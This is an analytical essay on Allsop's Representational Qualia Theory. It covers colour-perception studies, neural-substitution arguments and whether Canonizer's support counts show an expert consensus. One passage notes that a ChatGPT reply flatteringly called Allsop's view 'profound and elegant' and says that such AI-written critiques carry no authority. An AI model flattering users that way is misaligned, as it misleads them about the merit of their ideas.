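Michael Bannert and Andreas Bartels, neuroscientists in Tübingen, published a study in 2025 that avoids the separate maps Allsop complains of. According to PsyPost's *Neuroscientists can now predict what color you’re seeing*, they used a model trained on other people's brain activity to predict which colour a person was seeing. Each colour produced its own spatial pattern of activity in each visual area, and *The colors we perceive follow consistent brain codes in all humans*, from the Max Planck Institute for Biological Cybernetics, reports that these patterns were consistent across individuals.

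If a scanner could distinguish Ann's chemistry from Carl's, a model trained on Ann would classify Carl's strawberry as green. A shared model could therefore reveal the kind of difference that separate maps hide. But this study couldn't have revealed a chemical difference, because it used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures activity over millimetres of tissue. Technology Networks' *Do we all see red the same way* notes that the study tested only 15 people, all with normal colour vision, on three colours at two levels of brightness. Bannert himself said that the result doesn't show that one person's red looks the same as another's.

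Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Is my “red” your “red”?*, compared judgements of colour similarity instead of brain measurements. They asked 426 people with typical colour vision and 257 colour-blind people to rate the difference between pairs of colours drawn from a set of 93. From the ratings they built a map for each group of 128 people, with similar colours close together. They then removed the colour names and had a computer align two maps using only the distances between colours within each map. They checked which colours had been matched only after the maps were aligned.

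When the researchers compared groups with typical vision, a colour's best match was the same colour 51% of the time on average, against 1.1% by chance. The same colour was among the top five matches 94% of the time. Colour-blind groups matched each other about as well. Between a typical group and a colour-blind one, the best match was the same colour only 3.8% of the time.

This method never assumes that your red corresponds to mine, so it meets Allsop's complaint in a different way. It also counts against some simple inversions. If someone's redness and greenness were swapped and their other qualities stayed the same, a strawberry would look less like an orange to them than it does to most people, and they would rate the two colors as less similar. But if Carl's qualities all differed from Ann's while keeping the same distances from one another, his ratings would be identical to hers. Each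 participant also rated only a small fraction of the pairs, so the researchers could compare only groups, and a few people with inverted qualities could go unnoticed in the average.

Kawakita and colleagues say a structural match is necessary but not sufficient for two people to have the same qualia. They note that language models can produce a colour map that lines up with the human one, and they don't take this as evidence that the models are conscious. The philosopher Keith Allen makes the same point about language models in *Recent claims we all see the same colors are mistaken*. Bosten and Franklin (2025), in *Do color similarity judgments vary with age*, doubt that colour similarity ratings isolate qualia at all. Criticising a similar study of children and adults, they note that models of basic colour signals in early visual processing already account well for these ratings.

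These studies are close to what Allsop's paper suggests, which is to look for consistent physical patterns across brains, as scholars compared the languages on the Rosetta Stone. However, the paper leaves open how much people's qualities differ, so neither agreement nor disagreement between brains would have counted against his theory.

### Could any result count against Allsop?

Refuting the glutamate hypothesis would not refute the physical-qualities view or Representational Qualia Theory. A research programme can reasonably continue after its first guess fails, but Allsop sets no limit on the number of candidates for redness, so ruling them out one at a time would never show that none of them is redness.

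Allsop's statements about neural substitution weaken it as a test of the physical-qualities view as a whole. He predicted in 2022 that substitution would fail, and said in July 2025 that a success would only prove that the new system had no qualia. A failure would fit both statements. A success would refute the 2022 prediction, but under the 2025 statement it would not count against the view.

Allsop already held in 2022 that a system unable to report a changed quality didn't really have redness, so the later statement isn't a complete reversal. But it is hard to reconcile with his claim that redness has effects. If the redness the patient saw before the operation affected what the patient said, removing it should change what the patient says. If the patient talks exactly as before, either the redness is still there or it wasn't needed to produce those words. Allsop should count a successful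 substitution as strong evidence against his view.

Allsop gave his best answer on 16 August 2025, after Papaioannou suggested that the same redness might occur in a different material. Allsop agreed that it might and said that this would be "a reliably demonstrable physical fact". Someone could bind Papaioannou's material into Allsop's brain, and Allsop could then say whether it had the same redness or was more like his greenness.

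That describes a result that would count against both statements. Surgeons would replace the tissue without the patient noticing any change, and someone with an unaltered brain would then be bound to the replacement and find ordinary redness in it. The substitution would have succeeded, and the substitute would have qualia. But a good replacement sends the link the same signals as the original tissue, so the second person would say "that's redness" whether or not any quality had come across. If Allsop accepted that report, he would have lost the argument, but he could instead say that the link had only passed signals along without binding anything. He would need to say in advance how to tell binding from signalling, which he hasn't done.

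Papaioannou raised a different problem, that binding works only between compatible materials. For example, beings made of plasma inside a star might have human redness when certain neutrinos reach them, and nobody could ever find out. Allsop answered that even such beings could surely have several qualities bound together, but that doesn't explain how to bind one of them to a human brain. This is a smaller problem for Allsop, since a theory can be testable in people without being testable in every kind of being.

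### Does Allsop assume what he needs to prove?

Allsop says the successful substitute doesn't count because it works only by cause and effect, which is "blind to qualia". Papaioannou replied with a critique written by ChatGPT, which he endorsed. Its arguments are worth considering, but ChatGPT's authorship gives them no authority, particularly as Allsop had opened the same thread with a reply in which ChatGPT called Allsop's view "profound and elegant".

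Critics' main charge is that Allsop begs the question. The two sides disagree about whether a causal system can bind qualities into one experience, so calling causes blind to qualia only restates Allsop's position. Brains also seem to work by cause and effect. A system that combines sight and sound into "a red ball is bouncing" is already doing some sort of binding, and it is arbitrary to deny that a computer's version counts without naming a mechanism that brains have and computers lack.

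The critique is less fair in suggesting that Allsop puts binding outside physics. On 15 August Allsop said that science may already be describing it. The day before, Gordon Swobe had suggested that "cause and effect based observation" meant a description of the brain in the objective language of science, and Allsop replied, "sounds right, yes." On this reading, Allsop is claiming that a description of the brain doesn't tell anyone what redness is like, and many of his opponents would agree. But to dismiss the substitute he needs a second claim, that a system that runs on causes has no qualities, and this doesn't follow from the first. The phrase "cause and effect" makes the two claims easy to confuse.

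Allsop's independent argument for the second claim is that people know their own qualities infallibly. When a pencil standing in water looks bent, he says, someone can doubt that the pencil is bent, but not that their knowledge of it is bent and has their yellowness. Ordinary perception passes through a chain of causes, and any link can go wrong, as with the device that made the strawberry look green. Allsop concludes that if direct apprehension can't go wrong, it must be something more than such a chain.

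A functionalist can accept that nobody is wrong about how the pencil looks to them at this moment. If its looking yellow is just a state the person is in, there is no causal chain between the person and the state, and the state can still be part of an ordinary causal process. But this infallibility doesn't extend to remembering a colour, comparing it with another or describing it, and Allsop's experiments depend on people doing all three.

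In 2022 Resch asked whether Allsop was inferring what qualia are from how they seem. On that reasoning, red seems primitively real, so it is, and the brain must build its experiences of red out of this primitive stuff. Resch pointed out that life also seemed designed until Darwin.

Allsop can reply that redness is a special case, because how redness seems is what redness *is*. That may be true of what redness is like, but it leaves open what produces redness. In August 2025 Resch posted an example from his own writing. Middle C has the same pitch on a guitar and a piano, yet people hear at once which instrument is playing. Each sound seems to have a single, indescribable character, but the difference comes from a complicated pattern of overtones. Redness could likewise seem simple but depend on something complicated.

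Resch argued on the Extropy list that if glutamate has redness, a perfect simulation of glutamate has it too. Allsop answered that text alone can't tell anyone what redness is like, and that a simulation can't produce anything more than text can describe. In *GPT-4 on its inability to solve the symbol grounding problem*, Giovanni Santostasi (2023) called the claim about text both crazy and obvious, and asked for a real neuroscience experiment to support it instead of more thought experiments. He argued that science is supposed to explain redness, not to make the reader see it, just as nobody expects the blue line on a map to be wet or the engine in a blueprint to run.

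The claim about text doesn't need an experiment, because Santostasi agrees that reading about a brain doesn't make anyone see red. The claim about simulation does need support. A running computer is a physical process, not a page of text. Functionalists think the right program, once running, is like a car built from a blueprint, which can carry passengers even though the blueprint can't. Allsop thinks the running program is still like the blueprint. He added "at least, that is what I predict", but he didn't say what anyone would observe if the prediction were wrong.

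## Do Canonizer's support counts show a scientific consensus?

Allsop expects experiments to show what redness is, but he thinks neuroscientists aren't yet looking for it in the right way. He hopes Canonizer will persuade them to start. The last pages of his 2023 paper cite the site's support counts as evidence that there may be more agreement about consciousness than anyone realises.

### How a camp gains supporters

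*Canonizer 2.0* (Allsop, 2018), a message to the Extropy list, explains how the site works. The first person to take up a topic writes a statement of their view, which becomes a camp that others can join. When somebody arrives with a competing view, the two sides negotiate a statement of what they agree on and put it in a super-camp. Each side then sets out its differences in a sub-camp. Members who can't accept a statement may "fork" it by starting a rival camp with a different one. Allsop compares this with Wikipedia, where people who disagree end up deleting each other's edits. Canonizer keeps both versions and counts the supporters of each.

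Readers can also choose an algorithm that decides whose support counts. In *Ushering in the Millennium*, a talk to Mormon transhumanists, Allsop (2012) asked the audience to imagine picking a couple of hundred of the world's top experts and seeing what share of them backed each answer to a moral question. Different readers would pick different people, since they disagree about who is an expert and who is, in Allsop's words, a "spiritually blind person".

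Weighting support by whom each reader trusts could be a good way to get advice, but it's a poor way to measure consensus. Readers who trust people who think as they do will see high percentages for what they already believe. The algorithm also can reweight only people who have joined, so if most neuroscientists never sign up, no setting will show what neuroscientists think.

### Who are the 69 participants?

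Allsop reported in 2023 that 69 people had taken part in the topic on theories of consciousness, and that "more than 43 (63%)" of them supported Representational Qualia Theory. (Forty-three out of 69 is 62% and forty-four is 64%, so the total presumably includes fractional support.) He admitted that the sample was still small.

The main problem with Canonizer's sample is that its 69 participants chose themselves, and the paper doesn't say who they are. Ten thousand people who chose themselves this way could be just as unrepresentative. If someone had instead chosen 69 consciousness researchers at random and 63% of them had backed the theory, the share among all such researchers would probably be between 52% and 74%, which would be decent evidence of a majority.

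William Flynn Wallace, a social psychologist on the Extropy list, raised this problem in December 2018, when Allsop announced a new version of the site. In *Canonizer 2.0*, Wallace (2018) asked who the respondents were and what qualified them, and warned that the wording of questions can sway answers "wildly and inaccurately". Allsop replied that Canonizer was not a traditional survey, and mentioned plans to use it for topics such as global warming. Wallace again asked who the respondents would be, whether a national sample or the intelligentsia, and who would check the data.

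Allsop answered that traditional systems need vetting, but that on Canonizer, as on Wikipedia, the crowd does the vetting. Wallace found this much clearer. He now understood that Canonizer was a forum where people post ideas and data, and that it neither generates nor vets data itself. He called that a very good idea and said he would probably get involved.

Wallace's approval created a problem for Allsop. If Canonizer generates no data, the 63% describes only the people who signed up and doesn't measure what experts think. Allsop had told Wallace the day before that the aim was to find what people agree on and "measure it rigorously", but measuring expert opinion requires a sample of experts. Vetting by the crowd doesn't solve this, because it can check only whether a camp statement is clear and fair to its supporters, not whether the crowd resembles the field.

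Wallace's point about wording also holds. Pollsters try to find neutral wording and then keep it fixed, while people on Canonizer revise the wording until as many as possible will sign. Allsop regards this as a strength because "forking the camp reduces the consensus and influence of your camp", which gives everyone a reason to agree on terms. But it also gives them a reason to choose terms that each side can interpret differently. The functionalists and dualists in Representational Qualia Theory already define "quale" differently.

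Allsop had a similar difficulty in August 2025, when he tried the quiz Swobe had built to identify people's philosophy of mind. It classed him as a "reductive physicalist" with 27% certainty. He said he could have answered almost all the questions differently, depending on how he interpreted them. Canonizer is better in one respect, because people who dislike a statement can write their own. But two people who sign the same statement may still have interpreted it differently.

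### Counting rivals together

Even if the 69 participants were a perfect sample of the world's experts, the 63% would not support Allsop's view that redness belongs to a particular physical thing. A super-camp's total includes everyone in its sub-camps, and these contradict one another. The table gives an invented example in which 20 more functionalists join 100 participants.

| Invented numbers | At first | After 20 functionalists join |
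|---|---|---|
| Functionalist sub-camps | 35 | 55 |
| Dualist sub-camps | 15 | 15 |
| Physical-qualities sub-camp | 8 | 8 |
| Super-camp only | 5 | 5 |
| **Super-camp total** | **63 (63%)** | **83 (69%)** |
| Outside the super-camp | 37 | 37 |
| All participants | 100 | 120 |

Support for the super-camp rises from 63% to 69%, while support for the physical-qualities view falls from 8% to 7%. Each newcomer raises the super-camp figure that Allsop cites, even though they all reject his view of what redness is.

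The real breakdown of opinion was probably also unfavourable to Allsop. In 2022 he conceded that functionalists outnumber people who share his view. In April 2023, weeks after the *Journal of NeuroPhilosophy* had accepted his paper, he wrote to Resch on the Extropy list that there were "far more" people in the camp for qualia that arise from function, together with "other non physicalists", than "qualia are physical qualities people like me".

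The pooled total could be good evidence of a weaker agreement. If functionalists and dualists agree that conscious knowledge consists of qualities bound together, it's reasonable to count them together on that point. But functionalists have to read "intrinsic" loosely to accept the paper's definition of consciousness, so the total may overstate even this agreement.

The leading sub-camp has also changed. In July 2012 Allsop described property dualism as the "leading expert consensus" camp, with a functionalist camp growing quickly behind it. By 2023 he thought functionalists were well ahead of his own side. New arguments might have changed people's minds, or different people might have joined. The totals don't show which happened, and only the first would be evidence about the arguments.

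### Did Daniel Dennett agree?

Allsop particularly highlights Dennett's apparent support for Representational Qualia Theory. This support would be striking if it were real, because Dennett was the best-known critic of qualia.

*Currently leading “qualia” camp attacking Dennett’s “mistake”* contains an open letter to Dennett and the philosopher Keith Frankish. The property dualists on Canonizer were drafting an attack on a claim that people often attribute to Dennett, that we don't have qualia and it just seems as if we do. The functionalists proposed a milder reading, that experiences exist but have no *magical* properties beyond the causal structure of physics. The letter asked Dennett which reading was right.

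In a follow-up on the PhilPapers forum, Allsop reported that Dennett's response had led to a new functionalist sub-camp called "Dennett's Predictive Bayesian Coding Theory". He counted Dennett among those who "unanimously agree" with the doctrines of Representational Qualia Theory, but also wrote that Dennett "hasn't yet addressed the issue raised in the letter". So by Allsop's account, Dennett had not said whether the milder reading was correct, and agreement with the super-camp depends heavily on that.

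The 2023 paper makes a more careful claim, that even *supporters* of Dennett's camp place it under Representational Qualia Theory, and it cites a personal communication from Dennett to Allsop. Supporters of a camp named after Dennett can put it wherever they like, so the claim could be true whatever Dennett thought. Neither the post nor the paper quotes Dennett's message, so readers have only Allsop's description of it.

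Dennett's published views are easier to check. In a 2018 letter to the *New York Review of Books*, he replied to an attack by the philosopher Galen Strawson, writing that of course consciousness exists but it isn't what most people think. He said that to many people who reflect on it, consciousness seems to involve direct acquaintance with fundamental properties, or "qualia", and he called this "a philosopher's illusion". He accepted that people are acquainted with the *contents* of their experiences, such as a red strawberry, but not with special properties of the experiences themselves. He also said that people can be wrong about how this acquaintance works.

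That is very hard to reconcile with a definition of consciousness as bound "elemental intrinsic qualities". Baßler writes in *Qualia Explained Away* that Dennett also argued against treating felt experience as a "second medium", an extra form into which the brain translates information it already has. Allsop's paper describes something close to this, with the brain deciding at the end of the chain "what quality to render into conscious knowledge".

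The milder reading has some basis, since Dennett insisted that he wasn't denying consciousness. He may have told Allsop that he could accept the word "quale" if it meant little enough. But Allsop didn't always use the milder reading. In the April 2023 exchange, he wrote that Dennett is mistaken in saying "We don't have qualia, it just seems like we do." The functionalists had tried to explain away this same claim in 2012. If it was Dennett's view, he did not belong in the super-camp.

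One name makes little difference to a total of 43. Allsop is also surprised that "even" Dennett's supporters agree, and he offers this as separate evidence that the consensus includes sceptics, but Dennett's own writing counts against it.

### Surveys and debates among specialists

Allsop told Wallace that Chalmers had heard about Canonizer, had the same worries as Wallace and then "stole my idea" but carried it out in the traditional way. He said this produced the PhilPapers survey, which he called "a disaster" because, in his view, it reinforced the false belief that the field had no consensus. Allsop is the only source for this account, though the dates are compatible with it. Canonizer opened in 2006 and, according to PhilPapers (2020), David Bourget and Chalmers ran their first survey in November 2009.

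The survey at least starts from a defined group, professional philosophers. For the second round, in 2020, the organisers revised the questions after many rounds of public suggestions. They also included philosophers outside the elite departments and added 60 questions, according to SelfAwarePatterns' *What philosophers believe 2020 edition* (2021). Respondents could say that a question was too vague, which partly addresses Wallace's concern about wording. About 1,800 of some 7,700 philosophers replied, and those who did may differ from those who didn't. On consciousness, functionalism got about a third of the answers and dualism a little over a fifth. The identity theory, which says that mental states are brain states and is probably the closest option to Allsop's view, got about 13%.

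Allsop is right that such results can hide agreement. A functionalist and a dualist may both think that experiences have qualities, but the survey records only their disagreement because it asks about the matter that divides them. A fixed list of answers can also leave out some people's views. Conscious Entities' *Consciousness* (2019) criticized another survey, on theories of consciousness, for offering a very short list that omitted panpsychism (the view that consciousness is a basic feature of matter), illusionism and quantum theories. Anyone could have added these theories on Canonizer.

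This argument supports asking a different question, but it doesn't justify letting respondents select themselves. A pollster could ask the same philosophers whether they accept the statement of Representational Qualia Theory. Until somebody does, the PhilPapers figures neither confirm nor refute Allsop's claim of hidden agreement. They suggest that his narrower view is a minority view among philosophers, as he says it is on Canonizer.

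Scientists have also tried a method rather like Allsop's. In 2022 the Association for the Scientific Study of Consciousness held a public debate between proponents of leading theories. The organisers asked each speaker what their theory explains, how it works and which results might change their mind. Allsop asks Canonizer's camps the last question too. The proponents of five theories then wrote up their positions with the moderators in *Unpacking the complexities of consciousness* (Mudrik, Boly and colleagues, 2025). They concluded that there was "more controversy than agreement", even about what consciousness is and how to identify conscious states.

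They did find some common ground. Proponents of three of the theories listed functionalism as their metaphysical commitment, but integrated information theory says that an experience is a structure of causes and effects, not a computation or function. Mudrik and colleagues warn that these theories don't represent the whole field, so their paper doesn't show how many researchers hold each view either. Still, if there were a consensus on the nature of experience, people who had met to look for one would probably have found it.

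Allsop could point to other parts of the same paper. He complained in 2018 that every expert writes a book in a private vocabulary and that critics talk past one another, and Mudrik and colleagues likewise report an intense debate about whether the theories concern the same phenomenon. They add that researchers have paid less attention to what makes one experience differ from another, which is the question Allsop keeps asking. Francken and colleagues, who surveyed consciousness researchers, are more optimistic and see broad agreement that subjective experience is the thing to explain, though this is far from agreement that it consists of elemental qualities.

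### Is the count only a petition?

Allsop's best defence is that the count is meant to prompt experiments, not to prove anything. His paper calls the camps "kind of like a dynamic petition". He hopes that enough signatures will persuade experimenters to look for redness in the brain, and that their results will refute every camp except one, so that supporters of the others are "compelled to join THE ONE consensus camp". In the meantime, the site shows who holds which position and what would change their minds.

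This answers much of the criticism. A petition doesn't need a random sample, and a map of positions is useful even if only a few people have drawn it. Resch, who rejects Allsop's theory, called the attempt to sort these positions "daunting and admirable". But a petition reports a count of signatures, such as forty-three people who want neuroscientists to look for redness. Adding that 63% of participants support the theory contributes nothing unless the percentage is meant to describe people who haven't signed.

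Allsop has often used the numbers in that second way. In the 2012 talk he said that "well more than half of the experts" seemed to agree with Representational Qualia Theory. He had been asking experts at conferences what they believed for years, but he didn't say how many he had asked or how he chose them. Earlier in the talk he had mentioned that many of the site's participants were Mormon transhumanists. He also told the audience that the emerging doctrines were surprisingly close to what Joseph Smith, the founder of Mormonism, had taught. The resemblance gave that audience, unlike most neuroscientists, a reason to favour the doctrines, though it doesn't make them false.

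Leaving the decision to experiments is sensible, but they may not produce agreement as neatly as Allsop expects. Mudrik and colleagues cite a study which found that one can predict which theory an experiment will support from its methods, whatever the result. *Methodological issues in consciousness research* argues that theories of consciousness are unlikely to converge at all. Allsop's example of success is a Canonizer camp that data from the Large Hadron Collider refuted, but he didn't tell Wallace which camp. The data would have refuted it however many people had supported it.

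Allsop also gives popular support a role before the experiments are done. He told Wallace that the number of people a new argument wins over shows how good it is. People do sometimes change their minds because an argument is good, but they also do so because it is simple or flattering, or because they never heard the reply. By this standard, Allsop's own arguments for physical qualities have done badly, since he says that after more than two decades far more people side with the functionalists. He presumably doesn't conclude that the functionalists have the better arguments, and he would be right not to.

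At the 2012 talk, an audience member asked whether people always have to end up in consensus. The questioner worried that unity would turn into conformity, brought up the Tower of Babel and said that contention is useful. Allsop agreed completely that diversity matters. He said that variety in what people want is good and the site should track all of it, but that on questions of what is true, somebody needs to discover which beliefs are mistaken.

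That distinction is reasonable, and forking does give dissenters a place for a minority view. But what redness is made of is a question of fact, and Allsop wants everyone to converge on questions of fact. There his system rewards people for staying together, because a camp that splits loses influence. In his follow-up to the Dennett letter, he goes further and writes that, since the site shows which theories are best accepted, "one need not spend time" on arguments that most participants think are refuted. Allsop reckons that most participants reject the physical-qualities view.
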